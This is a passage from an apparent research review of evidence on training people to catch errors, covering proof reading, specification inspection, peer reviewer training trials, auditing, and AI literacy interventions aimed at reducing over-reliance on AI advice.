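The effect of training was *d* = 0.41 on the first test and 0.35 on the second. An effect of 0.35 would put the average trained student ahead of about 64% of untrained students. The overall benefit was statistically significant and did not shrink significantly between the tests. The difference on the second test alone would fall just short of significance (p is about 0.07).

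This is an impressive result for 15 minutes' work, and it shows some transfer, because students applied the method to proofs that were not in the booklet. They may have been learning a way of reading, which could last longer than the content of any one lesson. However, in a randomised study of 199 students learning statistics, self-explanation helped them acquire the material but not retain it (Ryan and Koppenhofer, 2022).

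### Understanding a valid proof and catching a bad one

All three experiments by Hodds and colleagues measured comprehension. Students read valid proofs and answered questions about them, but were not asked to judge whether an argument was valid. The three studies in Hodds's doctoral thesis on the same training, *Improving proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (2014), also concern comprehension. No published experiment appears to have tested the booklet on invalid proofs.

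There are good reasons to think that teaching people to explain a proof to themselves as they read would help them check it. Suppose a proof claims that a³ + 3a² + 2a is a multiple of 3 because its coefficients sum to 6. A reader who tries to explain why that follows should find that it doesn't. Reading to check and reading to understand may also be similar activities. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) compared the eye movements of experts and novices when they were told to read for one purpose or the other, and found negligible differences between the two kinds of reading.

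But explaining a text can make a reader too willing to accept it. The training tells students to explain each line, which suggests that every line has an explanation. In the first experiment, it did not significantly reduce the number of false explanations, but it did reduce remarks such as "How is this true?" Fewer such remarks are a good sign when the proof is valid, but when the proof is flawed, that question might be the first step towards finding the error.

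A reviewer following the same instructions for the hospital robot's specification could explain that the first rule makes the robot collect the medicine and the second makes it deliver the medicine. Both explanations sound sensible, but together they hide the flaw in the order of the visits. A better instruction would be to ask what forces the robot to collect the medicine before delivering it.

It is also unclear which parts of the training matter. *New Directions for Mathematics Education Research on Proving* (Weber and Savić, 2025) lists which self-explanation prompts work, and why, as questions that are still open. Feedback might strengthen the method. In a controlled experiment by Chen (2026), students who explained calculus in their own words and received feedback from a language model did better on transfer problems, despite doing far fewer practice problems.

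Giving readers the explanations in advance may be less effective. *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs* (Roy, Inglis and Alcock, 2017) tested "e-Proofs", in which a recorded voice explained each line while the screen highlighted the relevant parts. Students liked them. The 21 students who studied an e-Proof did about as well on an immediate test as the 28 who studied the same proof on paper. Two weeks later, the e-Proof group's average had fallen by 2.8 points out of 18, and the paper group's by 1.3.

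A second study suggested that this was because e-Proof users put less effort into reading when the commentary was not playing. This is consistent with the advice to tell overseers why a failed review went wrong, because that explanation comes after an attempt, while an e-Proof explains each line before the reader has tried to explain it.

### Training students to think of counterexamples

*Students' Logical Reasoning and Mathematical Proving of Implications* (Lee, 2011) tested whether training improved students' judgement of arguments. Lee taught three groups of 20 school students in Singapore about "if ... then" statements. One group learned with truth tables, which list when a statement is true or false. Another learned to look for violations of a rule. The third learned to look for counterexamples, cases in which the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false.

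This third method is close to what policy reviewers need, because a losing trajectory is a counterexample to the claim that every permitted trajectory wins. The group that learned this method improved more than the other groups on a test of abstract reasoning with "if ... then" rules.

The benefit did not clearly extend to checking proofs. One question presented an argument that a statement was true because it held in three examples. Of the 20 students in each group, the number who rejected this argument for the right reason rose from none to six in the counterexample group, from one to four in the truth-table group, and from none to three in the rule-violation group. Neither the overall improvement nor the difference between groups was significant, though a test with one question and so few students could easily miss a useful effect.

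Students in all three groups did improve significantly at judging a proof by contradiction, which assumes that a statement is false and shows that this leads to an impossibility. But that proof was valid, so they got better at accepting a sound argument rather than at catching a flawed one, and most students still failed to accept it. Lee also had no untrained group, so some of the change could have come from taking a similar test twice.

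### From reading specifications to inspecting them

The online tutor for linear temporal logic teaches people to read specifications, but its published results include no comparison with another way of learning. Software engineers have tested training that is closer to a reviewer's job, by giving people documents with known faults and counting how many faults they find. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) did this with 48 graduate students in teams of three, using requirements specifications, which describe what a program must do. Some students searched however they liked, and others used a general checklist. A third group used "scenarios", step-by-step procedures for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions. Each member of a team using scenarios looked for a different class.

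Reviewers with scenarios found a larger share of the faults than reviewers with checklists or those who searched as they liked. They were better at finding the faults their own scenario covered and no worse at finding the rest. The checklist group did no better than the group that searched as they liked. A checklist may include an instruction to check that the requirements are complete, but this is little help to someone who doesn't know how to find an omission.

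Porter and Votta later got similar results with professional developers, but an independent replication by Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, found no evidence that scenarios helped. It is therefore plausible, but not certain, that a definite procedure helps. Any benefit may depend on how well the procedure suits the document and how well reviewers have learned to use it.

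### Reviewing and debugging code

Results for program code are also mixed. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) assigned professional developers, most with little reviewing experience, to review code without guidance, with a checklist, or with a guided checklist that led them through the review step by step. The guided checklist helped more with a simple review, while the ordinary checklist helped more with a complex one. Overall, the researchers found no strong relationship between guidance and performance.

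This experiment and the inspection studies measured people's performance while they had the guidance in front of them. Like Hurley and colleagues' trajectory exercise, they do not show whether people would review better once the guidance was gone. That may not matter to an organisation that can give every overseer a written procedure, but it matters for judging what the training itself achieved.

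There is some evidence that people who are taught to debug programs can keep the skill and apply it elsewhere. Klahr and Carver (1988), in *Cognitive Objectives in a LOGO Debugging Curriculum*, taught children to debug in explicit steps: compare what a program did with what it should have done, use the difference to guess the type of bug, narrow down where it could be, then correct and retest the program. The children became better at debugging and at correcting written instructions that had nothing to do with computers.

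Debugging has a great advantage over policy review because the error has usually caused a visible failure. A child who sees the program draw the wrong picture knows there is a bug and has a clue to where it is. A policy reviewer sees no failure, so they cannot apply the first step of Klahr and Carver's procedure until they have built a losing trajectory.

Background knowledge may not make up for the lack of a checking procedure. *How Do We Read Formal Claims?* tracked the eye movements of 34 students as they read proofs about algorithms, and found that their previous preparation did not predict their performance well. The students were also poor at identifying what made people succeed, so asking good reviewers how they work may not be a reliable way to design a course.

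A scenario for policy review could instead start from the structure of the task. For each condition for winning, the reviewer would draw a timeline and mark every step at which a rule enforces that condition. In the earlier example of an agent avoiding an opponent, the timeline for safety would be blank from step 11 onwards. In a second scenario, the reviewer could take each pair of events that must happen in order and look for a rule that enforces that order. The reviewer would find no such rule in the hospital robot's specification.

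Unlike self-explanation, each of these procedures shows reviewers where to look for omissions, but it covers only a class of flaw that somebody has already recognised. Porter and colleagues' reviewers became neither better nor worse at finding other faults.

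## Does training help expert reviewers catch planted errors?

Most people in the studies of proofs and specifications were students, but journal peer review offers evidence about experts. Editors of scientific journals send submitted papers to other specialists, called peer reviewers, who look for weaknesses and recommend whether to publish. Like an overseer, a peer reviewer reads a complex document whose author presumably thinks it is sound, and its worst problem may be an omission.

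Peer review also suits experiments. Researchers can take a published paper, plant errors in it and count how many each reviewer reports. A large journal has hundreds of reviewers, so it can train a randomly chosen group and compare it with the rest.

Planted errors must be hard enough to find for a test to be useful. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set of errors was so basic that AI models found them too easily. To make good errors, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. The test did not measure false alarms, a weakness it shares with the main trial on human reviewers.

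### A day's training at the BMJ

The BMJ, a British medical journal, ran that trial with 607 of its reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) report the main results in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They randomly assigned the reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package based on the workshop, or no training. Both kinds of training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised controlled trial, an experiment that assigns participants to groups by chance.

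The researchers sent the same three papers to every reviewer who kept returning reviews. The papers were published reports of randomised trials, disguised and altered to contain nine major and five minor errors each. Reviewers assessed one paper before the training, another two to three months after it, and the last about six months later.

They missed most of the errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, give averages of 2.58 major errors out of nine on the first paper, 2.71 on the second and 3.0 on the third. The groups did about equally well on the first paper but differed after the training:

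| | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found, second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found, third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Recommended rejection, second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

On the second paper, the package helped reviewers catch one extra error (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.37) and the workshop 0.83 (0.47 to 1.19). *Keep calm and carry on*, a later commentary on peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. Using that figure, the effects were about 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations, which is respectable for a day's work or less, particularly after a delay of two to three months. Training did not significantly change how long reviewers took, whereas the trajectory exercise in Hurley and colleagues' experiment doubled the time.

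On the third paper, the differences shrank to 0.66 and 0.47 and were no longer significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for scores on the first paper and for the number of comparisons. They concluded that the evidence of a benefit had disappeared and did not recommend the training.

The trained reviewers found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, while the untrained reviewers found many more. Either the third paper was easier and the trained reviewers had lost part of their advantage, or the untrained reviewers had learned from doing two reviews and were catching up. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

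Dropout also complicates the results. Reviewers who stopped after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who continued (2.11 compared with 2.67). Response rates for the second paper differed between the groups, possibly because people who had not used the self-taught package did not send in a review, which would make the package look more effective than it was.

### Which errors reviewers missed

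The error that reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, meaning a faulty method of assigning participants to groups. In each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection found it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. Randomisation is a standard item to check in any trial, but noticing a problem with context requires some knowledge of the wider subject. Similarly, an overseer might check every time limit in a robot's specification without considering who else uses the corridor.

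The error counts may understate what reviewers noticed. One reviewer from an earlier BMJ experiment with planted errors wrote to Times Higher Education that they had called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. An experimenter would record this as three errors found and the rest missed. Stopping early could lower the scores of all three groups, but it could also distort the comparison between them if training made people more willing to write a complete list.

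The rise in rejection recommendations from 76% to 92% could come from better detection, greater suspicion or both, because rejection was the right recommendation for all three papers and no reviewer assessed a sound one.

The error counts are better evidence of skill, because a reviewer had to identify a particular error to get credit for it. But a reviewer who makes 20 criticisms will probably find more planted errors than one who makes five, and the trial did not count mistaken criticisms.

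### Ten trials and little improvement

A 2023 review by Hesselberg and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covered ten randomised trials of training for peer reviewers. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* summarises the findings. Each finding has a certainty rating of high, moderate, low or very low, which shows how far readers should trust the estimate.

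| Outcome | Intervention | Effect (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of nine | Reviewer training, one trial | 0.55 more (0.20 to 0.90) | Low |
| Review quality | Reviewer training, one trial | 0.13 standard deviations (−0.07 to 0.33) | Low |
| Change in review quality | Reviewer training, five trials | −0.15 standard deviations (−0.39 to 0.10) | Low |
| Completeness of reporting | Email reminders, two trials | 2 percentage points (−2 to 6) | Moderate |
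| Agreement between grant reviewers | Video course, one trial | 0.14 points (−0.07 to 0.35) | Very low |
| Change in agreement between grant reviewers | Individual feedback on scoring, one trial | 0.18 points (−0.14 to 0.50) | Low |

Cochrane's only clearly positive result is for finding errors. It comes from a single study of 418 reviewers, in which trained reviewers found 3.25 errors and untrained ones 2.7. These numbers match the BMJ trial's third paper, so the result does not independently confirm that trial. Cochrane reports a possible slight benefit from what seem to be the same data in which Schroter and colleagues saw no lasting one. Cochrane simply compared all trained reviewers with all untrained ones, while Schroter and colleagues tested each kind of training separately and made adjustments. A small lasting benefit seems more likely than none, but the evidence is thin because it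 comes from a single trial with many dropouts.

In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) showed a short training video to some of 75 public health professors and reported that it made their scoring more accurate and more consistent. Accuracy meant giving the score that the rating scale prescribed for a description. The result shows that people can learn a scale quickly, but the professors did not have to find a hidden flaw.

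*Reminding Peer Reviewers to Comment on Reporting Items*, by Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues, describes two trials in which reviewers received emails reminding them to check the ten most important items that authors often leave out of their reports. The reminders led reviewers to ask for more changes but did not improve the published articles, because nobody had to act on the requests. Authors ignored some of them, and journals rejected some of the papers.

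### Longer training and experience

A day of training may be too short, and Schroter and colleagues suggested trying something between a one-day workshop and a year of postgraduate study. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017) tested a programme that lasted about a year. They gave 78 trainee neurologists up to five papers to review, each with ten planted errors. Half the trainees were supposed to discuss each of their first four reviews with a mentor, who had a list of teaching points for each paper.

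Mentored trainees practiced with explanatory feedback, which research on learning suggests should work well. But they did not write significantly better reviews of the final paper than trainees without mentors, and their knowledge of research methods did not improve relative to that group's. Knowledge scores fell in both groups, by 8.5 points with mentoring and 13.9 without. Mentored trainees still felt they understood research methods better.

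The programme was less intensive in practice than planned. Trainees who answered a question about their meetings had attended an average of 2.8 out of four, and only 44 of the 78 trainees reviewed the last paper. Wong and colleagues graded the general quality of the reviews instead of reporting how many planted errors each trainee caught, so they could have missed an improvement in detection.

The trainees' confidence suggests that course evaluations can mislead. In the BMJ trial, too, about four in five people in each trained group expected their reviews to improve. An organisation that judges its overseer training by asking participants whether it helped will probably be told that it did.

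Experience alone does not seem to produce better reviewers. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Most aspects of a reviewer's background, including formal training in statistics or critical appraisal, did not predict better ratings. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which extended training in epidemiology and statistics was associated with better reviews, so the evidence on such training is mixed.

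Callaham later analysed reviews submitted to the same journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, between 1994 and 2008. Science News' *Peer review* reported that editors' ratings of reviewers fell over time, and that reviewers differed mainly in how quickly they declined. These ratings don't count the errors reviewers caught, and busy senior people may put less effort into each review. Still, an organisation should not assume that an overseer who has approved policies for ten years has become good at judging them.

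### Junior reviewers with a checking tool

The most impressive results come from people with almost no experience. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Each took a short online course and then checked one real manuscript with COBPeer, an online tool.

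COBPeer breaks the task into small questions. It covers eight areas from CONSORT, a standard list of what reports of randomised trials should contain, such as how the researchers assigned participants to groups and what harms occurred. For each area, the tool lists the details to look for, and the reviewer marks each as present or missing. The reviewer also checks whether the researchers switched the trial's main outcome from the one they registered in advance. In the course, learners practised on two extracts for each area and received a detailed explanation after each attempt.

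Chauvin and colleagues compared the junior researchers' answers with the reports that the journals' own reviewers had written on the same manuscripts. Pairs of experienced researchers supplied the correct answers. For the eight CONSORT areas, the junior researchers had what doctors call a sensitivity of 86%, compared with 20% for usual review. (In medicine, sensitivity means the hit rate, not d′.) Specificity, the share of complete items that reviewers correctly left alone, was 61% compared with 77%. Subtracting specificity from 100% gives the false-alarm rate, and the two rates then give d′ and response bias:

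| | Trained juniors with COBPeer | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85.7% | 19.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 39.1% | 22.8% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.34 | −0.11 |
| Response bias, *c* | −0.40 | 0.80 |

The junior researchers objected much more readily, but they were also much better at telling incomplete items from complete ones. Usual review did no better than chance. Across all nine areas, including switched outcomes, usual review classified an average of 5.03 correctly per manuscript, while the junior researchers classified 6.39. Someone who found no fault with any manuscript would have scored 5.46.

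The comparison is unfair to the journals' reviewers, because nobody had asked them to check these items, and when they didn't mention an item, the researchers counted it as judged complete. Experienced reviewers might therefore have found the gaps if they had looked, even though d′ was near zero. But the comparison favoured them in one respect, because it set the pooled comments of an average of 2.5 reviewers per manuscript against the work of one junior researcher.

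Accuracy also varied widely between items, which the overall figures don't show. For trial registration, the junior researchers caught 89% of the gaps and raised false alarms on only 5% of complete reports, a d′ of about 2.9. For harms, they flagged 97% of the incomplete reports but also 92% of the complete ones, a d′ of about 0.5. A similar difference had appeared during the course, when learners judged every registration extract correctly but only 41% of those on harms.

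Some of these false alarms probably came from the tool's strict standard, which counted an area as incomplete if a single detail was missing. The experts objected only if the gap would seriously hinder someone trying to combine the trial with others, so even learners who followed their instructions perfectly would have raised false alarms.

Detecting switched outcomes was harder because the reviewer had to compare two documents. The junior researchers caught 61% of switches, compared with 11% for usual review, but their false-alarm rate was also higher, at 23% versus 2%. The d′ values are much closer on this task, at about 1.0 for the junior researchers and 0.8 for usual review, although the latter estimate rests on only four hits and two false alarms. The main difference here may have been how readily people objected.

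We can't tell how much of the benefit came from the course, because every junior researcher had both the training and the tool, and the journals' reviewers had neither. The tool might have worked just as well with a page of instructions, or the course might have taught people to find the same gaps without the tool. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to randomly assign reviewers to the course alone, the tool alone, both or neither.

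### Teaching auditors to explain discrepancies

Research on auditors, who check companies' accounts, separates the parts of training more clearly. Auditors use ratio analysis, in which they compare a company's financial ratios with the expected values and look for an error that would explain any difference. For example, if a company records credit sales that never took place, its profit margin rises because it spent nothing to supply them, and the money customers owe rises relative to sales. An auditor who knows this pattern can suspect false sales from the ratios alone.

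*The Effects of Instruction and Experience on the Acquisition of Auditing Knowledge* (Bonner and Walker, 1994) tested combinations of instruction, practice and feedback for teaching this skill. Some learners received "how-to rules" and others "understanding rules". Judging by the names, the first describe the procedure and the second explain the reasons behind it.

| Instruction | Practice and feedback | Gain in knowledge? |
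|---|---|---|
| Any | No practice | No |
| Any | Practice without feedback | No |
| How-to rules | Practice, with only the outcome as feedback | No |
| Understanding rules | Practice, with only the outcome as feedback | Yes |
| Any | Practice, with an explanation as feedback | Yes |

A likely reason is that learners who understand why a method works can find their own mistake from the result alone, while those who know only the steps need someone to explain it. For policy review, a how-to rule might be "compare every time limit with the length of the task". An understanding rule would add that "always" restricts nothing outside its time limits. A reviewer who knew this and heard that an approved policy was flawed would be more likely to work out why. Most firms and universities taught only how-to rules at the time. Because explanations take up experienced staff's time, Bonner and Walker thought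 teaching understanding rules might save firms money.

Later research found that practice is not always necessary. Dillard-Eggers and Roberts (2010), in *An efficient method for acquiring auditing procedural knowledge*, taught ratio analysis with worked examples. Learners improved without practice or feedback, though how well the method worked depended on what they already knew. *Knowledge Acquisition in Auditing* (2001) taught novice auditors to judge whether property valuations were reasonable. Explanatory feedback and asking learners to explain the reasoning behind a judgement each helped, but combining them worked best.

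Like programmers who are debugging, auditors doing ratio analysis start from a visible sign of trouble, which policy reviewers lack.

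## Does teaching people about AI help them catch its mistakes?

Training in proofs, inspections and auditing teaches people about the work they have to check. They can also be taught AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them well. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends this because people who understand a system's abilities and limits can better decide when to rely on it. Teaching AI literacy also appeals to organisations because one course could serve overseers in every department.

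Most experiments on AI literacy concern single outputs rather than policies. Participants receive advice from an AI system and decide whether to accept it. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. In signal detection terms, rejecting wrong advice is a hit and rejecting correct advice is a false alarm.

### Four minutes of reading about ChatGPT

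In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The shorter one described ChatGPT and its strengths. The longer one also explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, showed screenshots of its mistakes, and ended with tips for using it. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text.

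The students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. Students could either use ChatGPT's answer or reject it and choose from four others. Overall, they accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers 52.1% of the time.

| | Short text | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (hit rate) | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| Correct advice rejected (false-alarm rate) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
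| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Response bias, *c* | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The rise in hits (bad advice rejected) was not significant, but the rise in false alarms (good advice rejected) was. The text seems to have made students more likely to reject advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Sensitivity (d′) fell, but this estimate is rough because it comes from group averages and each student saw only eight puzzles.

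Puppart and Aru doubt that the text caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because that should have made students reject more wrong advice too. But the students did reject seven percentage points more of the wrong advice, and the experiment was too small to distinguish this from the 18-point increase for correct advice. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on wrong advice runs from 13 points fewer rejections to 27 points more. Similarly, students who took longer to decide accepted less of both the wrong and the correct advice.

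Students who rejected an answer also had not necessarily found the error. Of the 69 times students rejected wrong advice, they then chose the right answer 22 times (32%). Guessing among the four remaining options would have been right 25% of the time.

Yet some of the errors were easy to find by comparing the solution with the conditions in the puzzle. In one puzzle, four people are 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, and two sums of their ages must be multiples of five. ChatGPT's solution used an age of 6, which is not on the list, and 21 of the 36 students accepted it. Another solution gave an object a weight of −200 grams, and 19 students accepted that.

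The text did not teach this check. It advised students to ask ChatGPT the same question several times, ask for its reasoning, and verify facts elsewhere. The students had only a screenshot, so they could not follow the first two tips, and looking up facts helps little with a logic puzzle.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite one by Chiang and Yin in which a short text reduced over-reliance. It warned people that an AI system did worse on unfamiliar data. This told them when to expect errors, which could help them separate good advice from bad. A statement that ChatGPT sometimes fails at logic doesn't do this, because it applies equally to all eight puzzles.

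### Two hours of practice with a chatbot

A longer workshop for younger pupils had more encouraging results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, at a French school. All solved six science problems with a chatbot's help, and 76 had attended a two-hour workshop two days earlier.

The workshop explained how chatbots produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. Pupils then practised a procedure in small groups. They read a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer, and, if necessary, revised the prompt or asked a further question. The practice topics differed from the science problems in the test.

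Each test problem came with a suggested prompt. Pupils did not know that half of these prompts left out important information, which made the chatbot likely to give a vague or incomplete answer.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a further question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
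| Average score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Pupils from the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final scores were modestly higher, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Their d′ for telling good prompts from poor ones was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the other pupils, but the difference was not significant. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they noticed. Replacing a good prompt with one of their own tended to worsen the answers of pupils without the workshop, but not those of workshop pupils.

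The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, and the classes may already have differed in scientific ability. The analysis left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. It also treated pupils as independent, although classmates share teachers and lessons. This can make a difference between groups look more certain than it is, and the p value for the final scores, 0.040, was already close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

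We can't conclude from these studies that practising a procedure works and reading facts does not, because the studies differed in other ways. The French workshop lasted about 30 times as long as the Estonian reading, and its pupils could question the chatbot during the test. They also had to notice that an answer was inadequate, often because the question was vague, while the Estonian students had to find a mistake in a plausible solution, which is closer to an overseer's work.

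### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Much longer training does not make people immune to bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

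| | Original advice | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered the reasoning score by 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, including three without errors. If the errors did not lower accuracy in those three, the physicians in the second group chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

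The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show that the course failed. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points too, or they might have lost 30. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether partly wrong advice was worse than none.

Experience in the task itself seems to offer partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists (from 79.7% to 19.8%) and by about 37 points among very experienced ones (from 82.3% to 45.5%).

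In a trial with 111 novice medical students, misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning takes seconds, so even a small benefit could justify it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments about an imaginary disease. Participants diagnosed each patient by deciding whether a picture of tissue had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave a recommendation for each of the first 60 pictures. It was wrong about ten of them, all of which had the same 60:40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

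In the first experiment, 175 university students heard that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about accuracy. When the recommendation was wrong, students who heard about the 20% error rate misclassified 13% of the pictures, those who heard that 80% were correct misclassified 20%, and those who heard nothing misclassified 29%. The group that heard about the error rate did significantly better than the uninformed group, but only in the second half of the AI phase. The 80% message made no significant difference, although it contained the same information.

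The second experiment, with 198 adults, tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The warning reduced errors on the pictures with wrong recommendations from about 30% to 17%. But in the third experiment, with 243 adults, the same warning made little difference. Those who saw it made errors on 32% of these pictures, compared with 35% for those who did not.

In the third experiment, people without AI help got only 4% of the same pictures wrong. Everyone else could have checked the AI's recommendation by looking at the picture, but many evidently did not trust what they saw or did not look carefully enough.

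In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people kept making the AI's mistakes after it was switched off. Those who had received no warning misclassified 24% of the relevant pictures, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used the AI. The unwarned group differed significantly from the group without AI, but the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people. However, the direct test of the warning is whether the warned and unwarned groups differed, and that difference was not significant either. The second experiment supports their conclusion better, because the warned group made fewer errors overall and its advantage did not change significantly once the AI was off.

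People who estimate an AI's error rate more accurately do not necessarily catch more of its errors. At the end of the first experiment, the uninformed group estimated that 22.3% of the recommendations had been wrong, when the true figure was 16.7%. The two groups that had received information about accuracy made worse estimates, but they had followed the wrong recommendations less often. An overseer could likewise be fully aware of automation bias, as the EU's AI Act envisages, and still accept a particular piece of bad advice.

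### Urging people to be sceptical

Some instructions go further and tell people to distrust the AI. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such an instruction in four experiments with 131 people. Participants either sorted geometric shapes into two types or decided whether images were real or AI-generated. They worked alone first and later with a simulated AI system. The system's recommendations started out about 90% accurate, but their accuracy fell in stages to 45% and then recovered.

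All participants heard that the AI was good at the task but could make mistakes. Peters and Scharlau also told one group to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. They added that some errors might be obvious and that human intuition was a useful guide to the rest.

The sceptical instruction barely changed what people did. The group that received it accepted 44.2% of the wrong recommendations and 85.1% of the correct ones, compared with 46.0% and 85.9% in the other group. Compared with working alone, d′ rose by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other. The clearest difference was that sceptical participants benefited slightly less from correct advice. Only one of the four experiments showed any advantage for scepticism.

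Peters and Scharlau say that the instruction worsened performance, but the effect was tiny. Their counts of accepted and rejected recommendations imply that the sceptical group classified 79.2% of the items correctly, and the other group 79.4%. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 79.7%, so neither group improved on the AI's accuracy. Peters was more cautious when she told TRR 318, the research programme behind the study, that the instruction had "hardly any impact" on the use of advice.

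If people had followed the instruction more strictly, it might have reduced their accuracy. Suppose an AI gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are correct, and a user rejects an extra ten at random. On average, the user will lose eight correct answers and avoid two mistakes. More suspicion improves accuracy only if people can direct it at the incorrect recommendations.

The results of the text, the warnings and the sceptical instruction are easier to compare as rejection rates:

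| | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Text about ChatGPT | 44% without, 51% with | 19% without, 37% with |
| Warning of a 20% error rate | 71% without, 87% with | Under 2% in both groups |
| General warning, second experiment | About 70% without, 83% with | Under 2% in both groups |
| General warning, third experiment | 65% without, 68% with | Under 2% in both groups |
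| Instruction to be sceptical | 54% without, 56% with | 14% without, 15% with |

The tissue experiments were the only ones in which warnings helped people catch more mistakes without noticeably increasing false alarms. Anyone could check the advice in those experiments by looking, so a person who became suspicious could look again and usually get the right answer. A suspicious person faced with a hard puzzle or a convincing fake photograph may only be able to guess.

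The timing of a warning may also matter. Peters and Scharlau gave their instruction once, before the task began. They mention an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed visible throughout did reduce over-reliance.

Changing how people receive AI advice, or paying them to be accurate, does not reliably help either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), different ways of displaying an AI's advice changed how often people followed it but not how well they distinguished correct advice from incorrect. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study by French and Italian researchers in which access to AI advice cut accuracy from 27% to 9%, and paying people for correct answers barely helped.

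### Teaching a procedure for checking answers

Of the three kinds of content, a procedure for checking looks the most promising because it gives people a way to act on their suspicions, but there is little direct evidence that it works. The French workshop combined a procedure with facts about AI, so it did not test the procedure alone. The physicians' course also covered critical evaluation, yet planted errors still misled many of the physicians.

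Teaching overseers a procedure for checking the AI is probably not enough by itself. Participants in the tissue experiments already had a simple and nearly perfect check, and many still followed the AI. Overseers may therefore also need to form the habit of checking before they accept an answer. A warning might help with the habit, but it cannot teach them how to check.

A larger trial has tested whether people keep using a procedure once they no longer have prompts. Xiong (2026), in *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, registered it on 30 August 2026, after it had finished. It involved 480 students in 24 classes at vocational colleges in Chongqing, China. A computer randomly assigned whole classes to learn about career decisions with or without access to a chatbot, and with or without a five-step procedure called TRACE:

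1. Identify the decision.
2. Review the evidence and how uncertain it is.
3. Assess the alternatives and their consequences.
4. Clarify the criteria and the trade-offs between them.
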